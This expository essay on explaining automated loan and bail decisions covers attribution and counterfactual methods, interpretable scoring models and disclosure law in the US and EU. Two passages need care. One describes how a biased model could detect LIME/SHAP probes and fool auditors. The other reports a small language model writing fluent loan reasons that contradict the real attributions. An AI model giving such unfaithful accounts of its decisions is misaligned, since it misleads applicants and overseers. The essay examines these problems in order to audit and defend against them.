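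Later work narrowed this criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, do produce different explanations when the network's weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the pictures and the task. When the researchers built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, guided backpropagation passed too.

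Exact SHAP values for a risk score can't fail in quite this way, because they must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. If scrambling the weights changes that difference, at least one of the values must also change.

A dishonest lender could exploit a different weakness in LIME and SHAP. Both methods test applications made by mixing answers from different people or altering answers separately, so many of these applications match no real person, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A lender could write a program that recognises these applications and scores them by a harmless rule, but scores real applicants by their race. The explanation would then mainly describe the harmless rule. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built extremely biased classifiers of this type, including some for the COMPAS data on defendants,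 and reported that these easily fooled both methods.

*SHLIME* (2025) continues the work on defences. It considers customers and regulators who can query a model for credit, bail or parole but can't look inside it. The trick depends on that secrecy and has little to do with neural networks, since a lender could disguise a points table in the same way. A regulator who had the program could look for the part that switches between the rules. Without the program, the regulator could still compare the lender's real decisions for different groups, because the disguise is only worthwhile if those decisions are biased.

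### The smallest change that reverses the decision

Counterfactual explanations avoid having to divide credit among inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the bank would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. She can understand this statement and, in principle, check it, even though it doesn't describe how the model works.

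A computer finds such statements by a method similar to training, except that the weights stay fixed and the computer adjusts the application, x, into a new one, x′, by minimising

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target y′ is a score that would change the decision, and d measures how far the new application is from the old one. The computer raises λ until the new score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest computing d by dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few variables. Yes-or-no variables need a different scale, because this measure of variation is usually zero for them.

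The choice of distance greatly affects which counterfactuals the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year marks from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes to these inputs that would lead to an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, some counterfactuals set race to a value such as 0.3, although only 0 and 1 were possible. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search produced grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Their preferred distance gave sensible results. For example, one student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 33.5 and a different race.

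The bank would have lent to our borrower if she had not moved, or if she had changed jobs as well as moving. The two changes are equally small, but one would have meant less disruption in her life and the other more. She can't undo the move, so a bank trying to help might tell her to change jobs. But the counterfactual describes only how her score depends on the answers on the form. Changing jobs might make her less likely to repay the loan, even though it would lower her risk score.

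Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals and taking into account which facts they can change. That would help the borrower, who would learn much more from both statements than from either one. With 100 variables, there may be very many ways to reverse a refusal, and someone at the bank has to decide which few to include in its explanation.

### Reasons written by a language model

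Most applicants would learn little from a list of numbers such as +0.25, so some developers have a language model write the reasons in prose from the attributions. Pratama and Tseng built a system like this for their loan data. They gave a small language model the four strongest attributions, told it not to invent anything, and used settings that made it produce the same text each time.

They then checked one result closely. The applicant was 34, earned $92,000, rented a home and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The risk score was 0.94. The size of the loan contributed by far the most to the score, but the text left it out. According to the text, the applicant's age, income and business plans all increased the risk, but in the attributions all three reduced it. The text was fluent and would probably have satisfied a busy loan officer.

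Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that one case can't show how often this happens, and their language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, is tiny by current standards. They suspect that it relied on common associations, such as business ventures being risky. A larger model may copy the directions more reliably, but their remedy doesn't depend on the model's size. A program can check that the text gives only reasons that were supplied, states the direction of each correctly and includes the strongest one. If any check fails, the program can send a standard form instead.

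Even a text that passed would be faithful only to the attributions and would share their weaknesses. The problem is worse when a language model both recommends the refusal and writes the reasons for it, because there are no separate attributions to compare them with. The model can produce a plausible sentence about low income because such sentences are common in its training text, whether or not income affected the recommendation. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) raised the same objection to earlier systems, whose explanations of their own decisions might not match the process that produced them.

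A bank can test for omissions by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's surname. If the model recommends a loan for one and a refusal for the other, but gives only income as the reason for the refusal, it has left out something that changed the decision. The bank would have to run each application several times, since a language model's answers can vary by chance. If the recommendation doesn't change, the surname probably made no difference in that case, but the reasons given might still be false. Barez and colleagues likewise treat a model's reports about itself as something researchers have to validate. Until a lender has done this for its own system, it has no good grounds for presenting the model's stated reasons as the reasons for its decision.

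### What an applicant can do with the explanation

The best defence of these methods is that people often want an explanation so they can act on it, and may not need to know how the network works. Wachter and colleagues name three aims for explanations: understanding why the decision was made, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what to change to get a better result. They add that counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their data.

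The defence succeeds most clearly when the aim is to correct mistakes. If the bank tells our borrower that it would have lent to her had she not moved, and she has lived at the same address for ten years, she knows that its records are wrong. If she did change jobs and the bank missed it, the other counterfactual would reveal that. The owner of the program that scored the defendant could likewise tell him, without publishing the formula, that his rating would have been low without the two missed court dates on his record. He could then check whether the dates were really his. A printout of all the data used would catch more mistakes than a few counterfactuals, but the counterfactuals would show him which mistakes mattered.

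They can also help people change the outcome, under stricter conditions. The applicant must be able to change the fact in question while the other facts stay the same, and the bank must still be using the same model when she reapplies. Gilpin and colleagues contrast earning $1,000 more a month, which a rejected applicant might manage, with the time of the application, gender or ethnicity. Attributions are less suitable for this, as the borrower's two credits of +0.25 showed. Advice about the future comes too late for the defendant's hearing.

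Contesting a decision is harder. If the smallest change that reverses a refusal includes the applicant's race, her treatment depended on race, and she can use this as evidence. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In their own results, the network used race, but the counterfactuals for white students did not change it. They think large statistical comparisons are likely to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

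Developers also use attributions to find out when a model is relying on something irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted messages by whether they were about atheism or Christianity, with 94 percent accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. An approximate explanation was good enough here because the developers could confirm the problem in the data and fix it.

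The borrower may accept all the facts on the form and still think it unfair to hold her move against her. The counterfactual helps her state that complaint precisely, because it shows that the bank would have approved the loan if she had not moved and everything else on the form had stayed the same. But she depends on the bank to choose which changes to test and to report the results honestly. If the bank used a short points table instead of a neural network, she could work out for herself every change that would reverse the refusal.

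## Whether an interpretable model could do the same work

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that lenders, courts and hospitals should use such models instead of training a black box and then computing explanations for it.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that logistic regression or a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a deep network when the data come as a well-prepared table with meaningful columns, such as income or the number of missed payments. For such data, she rejects the common assumption that giving up a complicated model would mean worse predictions, and so more bad loans or more crime. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different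 algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on the same data. Her team could read the models, which helped them find mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin also argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the model and make the black box unnecessary. This is a fair objection to surrogates such as LIME, which imitate the model, but too strong as a general claim. A counterfactual explanation such as "The bank would have lent to you if you had not moved" leaves out nearly everything about the network and can still be exactly true. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason. Several changes might reverse a refusal, and the bank doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant, who may not know either until she has tried one, such as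 getting a raise.

Rudin's most practical argument is that people using an interpretable model can see which facts it leaves out. According to her, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so the judge has to take it into account separately, and many judges may not know this. A judge with a points table would easily see that the seriousness of the charge was not included.

### A loan decision on one page

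Suppose the bank replaces its network with this invented table and refuses anyone who scores 1 or more:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Moved home this year | +1 |
| Changed jobs this year | +1 |
| Did both | −2 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 |
| Has at least five years of credit history | −1 |

Our borrower moved, kept her job, missed no payments and has three years of credit history. She scores 1, so the bank refuses. She can see for herself that she would have got the loan if she had not moved, if she had also changed jobs, or if her credit history were two years longer. She can also ask the bank what evidence it has for the first row.

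Once an analyst has listed the possible rows, a computer can choose the points. RiskSLIM, a program that Rudin describes, tries whole numbers from −10 to 10 for each input variable and looks for the table with the best balance between accuracy and the number of rows. One of its tables estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. Past arrests add at most two points, an arrest for breaking a local ordinance adds one, being 18 to 24 at release adds one, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 1 means a risk of 50 percent, and a total of 2 means 73.1 percent. A man with two past arrests, neither for a local ordinance, gets one point for them, so he scores 2 if he is released at 24 and 1 if he is released at 25. A 23-point difference in estimated risk between those ages is hard to defend, but anyone who reads the table can notice it and object.

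A *rule list* is another kind of interpretable model. CORELS, a program that finds such lists, produced this one from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
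4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ·(number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1 percent of the cases to be worth including. If three rules got 34 percent of cases wrong and a fourth reduced this to 33.5 percent, the totals would be 0.37 and 0.375, and the program would keep the shorter list. Finding the best list is computationally hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found it in under a minute on the Florida data.

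### The FICO challenge

In 2018, FICO, which produces the main consumer credit score in the United States, published records of about 10,000 homeowners' credit lines, with 23 input variables. It asked researchers to build models that could predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain those models.

Two rules with three conditions each won first place. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes the software behind this entry, the rules were right about 72 percent of the time, and the best model of any kind about 74 percent. FICO judged the explanations by asking data scientists to guess the model's predictions from them. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) objects that a program could pass this sort of test by predicting accurately, without explaining anything well. The prize is therefore weaker evidence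 than the accuracy figures.

Another entry, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, came from a team that included Rudin and won a separate recognition award. They sorted the 23 variables into ten groups, such as those about missed payments or the length of the credit history. Each group k has its own points table, and the sigmoid function, written σ, turns its total into a risk. A weighted sum then combines the ten risks:

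group risk rₖ = σ(bₖ + points from the variables in group k)

final risk = σ(b + Σ αₖ·rₖ)

This model has the same form as a small neural network with ten hidden units. But each unit receives only one to four related variables, so the team could name every unit before training. They also required that the estimated risk never fall when a known risk factor gets worse.

However, the calculation is transparent only as far back as its inputs. One of them is an "external risk estimate", which adds 1.799 points if it is below 64 and subtracts 1.094 if it is 81 or more. The estimate itself summarizes other risk markers, so a borrower whose estimate was 62 couldn't learn from the points table how it was calculated.

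Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, later compared this model with many others on the FICO data. They trained most of the others twice, once on the original variables and once after dividing each variable into ranges, as in the points for the external risk estimate. Ranking quality is the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher score than a random person who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

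| Model | Accuracy, original variables | Accuracy, ranges | Ranking quality, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups with points tables | not tested | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| One large points table | not tested | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (many small trees, each correcting earlier ones) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
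| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

Dividing the variables into ranges improved the network's accuracy by almost five percentage points, while the accuracy of the network and the large points table differed by only half a percentage point. A network's special advantage is finding interactions between variables by itself, as the loan network did with moving and changing jobs. In these data, any interactions seem to have added very little to what a plain sum could predict.

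The comparison has some weaknesses. Rudin complains that researchers tend to put more effort into tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with, and here her team was testing its own model. The borrowers were also unusual, since about half of them defaulted. Finally, models with similar accuracy differed widely in how well they ranked borrowers by risk. The method behind the winning two rules reached 71.1 percent accuracy, but its ranking quality was only 0.62. If a rule sorts people into just two groups, a bank can't use it to see who is riskier within a group, which the bank needs to know to set interest rates or move its threshold.

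These 2021 results also predate recent *tabular foundation models*, which are large networks trained in advance on many different tables so that they need little or no further training on a new one. The lender would have to repeat the comparison on its own data, with well-prepared variables for both models, to learn whether such a network would beat a good points table.

### What two percentage points are worth

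If a black box classifies 74 percent of applicants correctly and two short rules classify 72 percent correctly, choosing the rules means 200 more mistakes for every 10,000 decisions, which would matter to a large lender. But the figure does not show whether the extra mistakes are loans to people who default or refusals of people who would have repaid. It also does not show whether they fall mainly on some groups, such as young people with short credit histories.

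The FICO data are a poor source for learning who would gain approvals, because they record payments made after an account was opened, and people whom lenders turned away have no payments to record. A bank that defends its network by saying the network approves more people should therefore have to show how many additional borrowers were approved, who they were and how many repaid. Better average accuracy is not enough to support that defence.

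### Predicting arrests from age and past convictions

The best-known comparison in criminal justice is *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), which found that a weighted sum of two variables, a defendant's age and number of past convictions, predicted recidivism about as well as COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that their logistic regression with seven variables was right 66.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS.

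Equivant, which owns COMPAS, disputed the study in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It wrote that the risk score uses six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had reported, and that most of the others measure a person's needs. It also suspected that they had developed and tested their two-variable model on the same people, which would make the model look better than it was. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on the same Florida data in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got a similar result, with 68 percent accuracy for their own logistic regression and 65 percent for COMPAS.

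If equivant is right about the six inputs, one of Rudin's arguments against COMPAS becomes much weaker. She calculates that if staff enter 1 percent of more than 130 facts wrongly, over half of all questionnaires will contain an error. With exactly 130 facts the figure is 73 percent, but with six it is only about 6 percent. (It would be higher if each of the six inputs combined several answers.)

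Lin and colleagues also show why equal accuracy can mislead. In one of their data sets, 11 percent of defendants were arrested for a violent crime within two years. COMPAS and the logistic regression were both right 89 percent of the time, but a rule predicting that nobody would be arrested would have been right just as often. In two other data sets, they added ten facts, such as employment and drug use, to the basic five. Accuracy hardly changed, but the model got better at ranking people by risk. In one of these data sets, the half of the people that the model ranked as riskiest included 80 percent of those who later returned to prison.

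A model with two variables can be as accurate as one with more variables and still be worse for deciding whom to supervise. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues add that age and past convictions can't show a probation officer whether treatment or a new job has reduced somebody's risk. Both are good reasons to include more variables, but neither requires an opaque model. Lin and colleagues' better model was still a logistic regression.

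None of this evidence compares a neural network with a points table. COMPAS seems to be secret rather than complex, and Rudin points out that it did not come from a machine-learning algorithm. The Florida results therefore show that a secret formula gave courts little extra accuracy. Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predict reoffending about equally well. All these studies are about new arrests or returns to prison, whereas our defendant's score was for the risk of missing a court date.

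### Why simple models might keep doing well

Rudin's explanation relies on the Rashomon set, the set of models that are nearly equally accurate on the same data. If this set is very large, she argues, it probably contains at least one simple model. The 78 nearly equal points tables that Singh and Castillo found in the Catalan prison records fit this idea, though their search considered only points tables. Rudin's argument is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

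She also thinks having many good models is an advantage, because experts can choose the one that makes the most sense to them. This helps the experts more than it helps a prisoner who would be rated low-risk under half of the acceptable tables, since the prisoner's rating depends on which table the experts choose.

### Long lists, proxies and pictures

Interpretable models can grow too long to follow, like the points table with 5,000 rows, and even a short rule list can be awkward to explain. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who missed a payment, then refuses anyone who moved home, and lends to everyone else. Someone reading down the list would tell our borrower that she was refused because she had missed no payments *and* had moved. The first condition is irrelevant, since the bank would also have refused her if she had missed one. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations people read off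 interpretable models can contain any number of such irrelevant conditions, and that a program should compute shorter explanations. For decision trees and rule lists, a program can do this quickly and guarantee that the explanations are correct. The objection therefore amounts to a recommendation to use interpretable models with some extra software.

Rudin's answer to the problem of length is to use rules joined by "or". A bank might refuse anyone who has a short credit history and a bad past account, or at least four bad past accounts, or a recent missed payment together with many accounts in arrears. Even if there were hundreds of these rules, the bank would only have to show an applicant one that applied to her to explain the refusal. That rule might not tell her how to get the loan, because if three rules apply to her, she has to avoid all three. Regulators would still have hundreds of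 rules to check for discrimination.

An interpretable model can also discriminate through *proxies*, variables that stand in for something the lender or court should not use. Rudin grants that age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the recidivism data she has worked with. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's remark that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. A table that adds points for past arrests will carry some of that difference into its scores. Rudin replies that people can detect and debate bias more easily in a model they can read. A defence lawyer can indeed challenge the row for past arrests directly, but would still need arrest data to show what was wrong with it.

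The hardest objection to answer seems to be that some data has no meaningful columns. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that simple models can't adequately represent many interesting real problems. One pixel of a photograph means nothing by itself, so a points table for pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep networks are far better at images and proposes changing how they work. In one network for identifying birds, training picks out parts of example pictures, such as a typical head or throat of a particular sparrow. The network then compares parts of a new picture with these examples and adds up the similarities. Its explanation, "this part looks like that one", describes steps it actually carries out, and Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones her colleagues adapted them from. But the network also learns how to measure similarity,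 and people can't necessarily interpret that measure.

A raw list of every payment into and out of a bank account has more structure than a photograph but less than a form. Analysts can turn it into columns such as "months since the last overdraft" and put these in a points table, but they may miss a useful pattern that a network would have found. Rudin replies that if a pattern is important enough to improve predictions, a skilled analyst might also find it and build it into an interpretable model. That is plausible for one strong pattern but less so for thousands of weak ones that matter only in combination.

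### How often the choice is real

*Stop comparing spells* imagines a hard choice between two models that predict cardiac arrests in intensive care. One uses five familiar measurements and detects 75 percent of coming arrests, while the other uses hundreds of variables and detects 85 percent, but nobody can fully interpret it. The paper argues that gaps like this often exist because nobody has put enough work into the simpler model. That will sometimes be true, but a hospital that had done this work and still found the gap would have a strong reason to use the opaque model.

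In lending and bail, the gap doesn't seem to be that large, at least with the usual kinds of data. On the FICO records, the good interpretable models lost no measurable accuracy, and even two short rules lost only about two points. In the Florida data, short models did as well as the commercial product. A court that uses age, charges and past offences therefore has little basis for claiming that it needs an unexplained score to get an accurate one. A lender with ordinary credit records is probably in the same position, although a small improvement in ranking applicants can be worth a lot of money to it. A lender that uses raw transactions or text may well have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, and only a test on its own data can show how much accuracy it would lose with an interpretable model.

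Companies have little reason to run that test. Rudin notes that a firm can charge for each prediction from a secret model but can hardly charge for three rules that anyone could copy. Careful interpretable models also take more work and expertise to build. She therefore suggests that the law might forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule, under which anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This second rule would be easier to apply because nobody would have to decide in advance what counts as equal performance. The reported accuracy would also help our borrower. If the bank's network were only half a point more accurate than a table she could read, the bank would have to justify withholding an explanation from her for so small a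 gain.

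## What a rejected loan applicant must be told

United States law requires a bank to tell a rejected applicant why it refused her, in a letter known as an *adverse action notice*. The bank doesn't have to choose a readable model, or report how well one would have performed. If it uses a network with two million weights, it still has to turn a score into a few phrases she can read. The rules on credit decisions differ mainly in how much of the calculation those phrases have to convey.

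### From a score to a letter

Suppose the network gives our borrower a risk score of 0.62 and the bank refuses anyone above 0.5, as in the earlier example. A program computes an input attribution for her score and picks out the facts that raised it most. It looks these up in a list of numbered standard phrases, which lenders call *reason codes*, that the bank's staff have prepared. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes most consumer lending rules, offers a sample form with phrases such as "length of residence".

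The attribution needs a group to compare her with. In these invented figures, the people whom the bank only just approved have an average score of 0.48, and all applicants together have an average of 0.30:

| Fact on her application | Standard phrase | Effect on score, compared with people just approved | Effect on score, compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months at her address | Length of residence | +0.06 | +0.07 |
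| Income varies from month to month | Temporary or irregular employment | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Debts are high for her income | Excessive obligations in relation to income | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Three years of credit history | Limited credit experience | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| The other 96 facts | (none) | 0 | +0.03 |
| Total | | +0.14 | +0.32 |

If the bank reports two reasons, her letter lists her residence and employment under the first comparison, but her credit experience and debts under the second. The two letters share no reasons, although the applicant, the network and the score are the same. If the bank reported four reasons, both letters would list the same ones in a different order.

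The official commentary on the federal rules allows lenders to select reasons using either comparison, or by other methods. Its wording suits a points table, which gives each fact about the applicant its own points. A network doesn't score each fact separately, so the attribution method has to assign those scores.

The letter also omits how the facts worked together. In the earlier example, a recent move and an irregular income formed a single pattern that raised the borrower's score, but the letter lists residence and employment as if each had counted against her independently. She doesn't learn how much each fact mattered, how close she was to the threshold, or whether another equally accurate network would have approved her.

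### The federal duty to give principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the bank must notify our borrower of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It can include the reasons in that notice or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them.

The lender must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons for the rejection. It can't just write that she did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

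Federal law entitles the applicant to know the main factors in her rejection, but the bank doesn't have to explain how or why they counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The bank must disclose a factor even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

A bank can meet this standard with a neural network if it can show that the reasons it gives are accurate. Showing this is harder than producing the reasons, because an attribution can misrepresent the network. The applicant may also learn little from an accurate reason. With loan data like Pratama and Tseng's, a notice might cite the lender's own loan grade instead of the earlier default that led to it, which would come close to saying only that she had failed to reach a qualifying score.

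In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. It also warned that explanations computed after the fact are approximations, and that lenders must be able to validate them. In Circular 2023-03, it added that a lender whose algorithm refused someone because of their profession could not tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" just because that was the closest reason on the sample form. If the algorithm relied on where a customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

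The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025. This removed a helpful interpretation, but a circular can't create or cancel a lender's duties under the Act, so the borrower's rights don't depend on whether the 2023 circular remains in place either. A bank that can't identify its principal reasons for rejecting an applicant still violates Regulation B, because the regulation contains no exception for complicated models.

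The CFPB revised Regulation B in 2026. The proposal for that revision, published in November 2025, would stop treating unintended disparities between groups as a violation of the Act, and would narrow the rules on discouraging applicants and on special lending programs for disadvantaged groups. It did not propose changing the duty to give specific principal reasons. But if unintended disparities no longer count as violations, a borrower who suspects that her recent move is a proxy for her ethnicity has fewer ways to challenge its use, and the reasons in her letter matter more.

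Supervisory guidance does little to help a rejected applicant. The Federal Reserve addresses its model-risk guidance, SR 26-2, to banks. Guidance of this kind covers testing models and managing their weaknesses. Examiners may question a bank about how it chooses its reasons for a rejection, but the guidance gives applicants no right to an explanation.

If the bank used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to any credit score the bank relied on and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if recent credit inquiries were one of them. These factors explain the credit bureau's score, not the bank's decision. Under the commentary on Regulation B, they cannot replace the bank's reasons for the refusal, nor can the bank's reasons replace them. The applicant could therefore receive two lists, produced by two companies using different models.

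### Does Colorado require reasons?

Colorado has tried to extend duties like these to decisions about jobs, housing and insurance. Its 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required companies to disclose the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision and how much an AI system had contributed to it. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

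The new law covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, that helps someone make a decision about a person. The bank's network and a one-page points table could both qualify. Before using such a system, a company must tell people, and a prominent public notice is enough. After an unfavourable decision, it has 30 days to give the person a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it, a way to request details about the system and the data it used, and an explanation of their rights.

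The statute's list does not include the principal reasons for the decision. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) accordingly says the new Act omits the old one's detailed consumer disclosures. But other law firms and commentators tell companies to prepare principal reasons. National Law Review's *What Colorado's proposed AI rules demand of the model behind your loan* (2026), for example, treats them as required whenever a lender decides against an applicant.

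These accounts differ because they describe different documents. The requirement to give principal reasons appears in the draft that the state published in August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under this draft, a company can't satisfy the law by citing its internal standards. It must name the principal reasons and also disclose:

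- any risk score behind the decision, with the personal data that produced it;
- any inference it drew about the person, and the data behind that inference;
- any fact that led to automatic rejection.

A tenant charged a high deposit might learn that a program scored her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score. Regulation B doesn't require a bank to tell a borrower that much about its own risk score.

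According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), a revised draft of 6 October kept principal reasons, scores and inferences among the required disclosures. The Department adopted final rules on 19 November. Sheppard's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing And Debt Collection* (2026) confirms that they require disclosures within 30 days, but it is unclear from the summary whether these still include principal reasons. The statute doesn't appear to expressly require principal reasons, though both drafts did, so a company needs to check the adopted wording to find out whether it must give them.

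If the final rules do require them, one could reasonably argue that the Department went too far. The legislature used the phrase "principal reasons" in the 2024 law and left it out of the replacement. It also knew how to write a similar requirement, because the new Act requires a person who reviews a decision to have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the system's output. Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that several provisions of the October draft went beyond the statute.

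On the other side, the legislature told the Attorney General to clarify what the disclosures should contain and to ensure that people get "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions". It would be hard to give a meaningful explanation of a network's role in a refusal without mentioning any reason for its score. I find this argument a little stronger, because the statute lists what the rules "may include", so the list is not exhaustive, though a court could reasonably disagree.

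#### What the borrower would gain

This dispute matters less for our borrower than it seems, because federal law already entitles her to the principal reasons for her rejection. Under the Colorado statute, a lender doesn't have to send a second letter if its federal notice also satisfies the state's requirements. In the August draft's example of a rejected personal loan, the lender can add the information about the system and the applicant's rights to its usual federal notice. The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents lenders, welcomed this as a clear standard. But financial companies at the October hearing were still worried about duplicate or conflicting notices, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

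The Colorado law would give her the name and developer of the network and the sources of her data. She could also have false information corrected, such as a move in the bank's records that never happened. She couldn't demand to have the 0.62 changed, because the law excludes predictions and scores from correction.

She could also ask a person to reconsider the refusal, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must not simply defer to the score, and must understand the principal factors behind the output. A bank that can't identify those factors can't provide such a review. The bank therefore has a strong incentive to be able to find its reasons, even if the statute alone doesn't require it to send them to her.

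The August draft's requirement to give principal reasons would make more difference where federal law doesn't require a notice. In one of the draft's examples, a bank uses a system to decide which overdue credit card accounts to send to debt collectors. Regulation B doesn't treat this as a refusal of credit, but the draft would require the bank to tell the customer that it had inferred from her location, credit score and payment history that she was unlikely to repay.

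#### Companies that cannot explain and companies that will not

The August draft clearly distinguishes secrecy from opacity. A company may withhold a trade secret if it tells the person it has done so, but it doesn't comply if it is unable to explain how the system influenced the decision or to give the principal reasons accurately. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* concludes that an employer could not use a tool whose vendor can't supply the reasons behind an individual output.

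This wouldn't ban neural networks. A bank that had tested its attributions thoroughly could argue that it knew its principal reasons, even if nobody could follow all two million weights. But a bank that used its software's phrases without checking them would have a weak case. The draft doesn't specify how accurate an explanation must be, so a regulator or court would have to decide how much testing was enough.

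For now, nobody can enforce any of this. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under the Act, and the AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Under the court's order, he can't enforce the Act until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion to block it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion, which would be until 17 December. Companies will usually also get 60 days to fix a violation before the Attorney General can sue. He has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", though Crenshaw points out that such a promise doesn't bind him.

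This law does not help a defendant awaiting trial. Bail is not on its list of covered subjects, and Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department considers state and local governments outside the Act.

#### California's narrower rules

California's regulations, which have a compliance date of 1 January 2027, entitle a person who asks to a fuller account than Colorado's statute does. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), a company must explain how the system processed the person's information to produce its output, and how the company used that output. Taft's *Reminder* (2026) describes this as a plain-language explanation of the system's purpose and logic.

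California's rules apply only if the system replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so they don't apply if a loan officer knows how to interpret the score, weighs it with other information and has authority to depart from it. Colorado's might still apply, because a score can materially influence a person's decision. The underlying California privacy law also exempts much of the personal information that banks hold under federal financial privacy law, so the borrower may get little from California's rules.

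### Access to the logic in the European Union

If our borrower lived in Germany or Austria, she would rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 15, she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

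For years it was unclear how this applied to credit scores, because one company often calculates the score and another makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the question in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, for information about the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but withheld the exact factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it had made no decision, since that was up to its customers.

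The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants would have been left without an explanation, since the lender would not have known how the score was calculated, and the credit bureau, which did know, would not have had to explain it because it had not made the decision. This problem can arise with a points table as easily as with a neural network.

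#### What counts as an explanation

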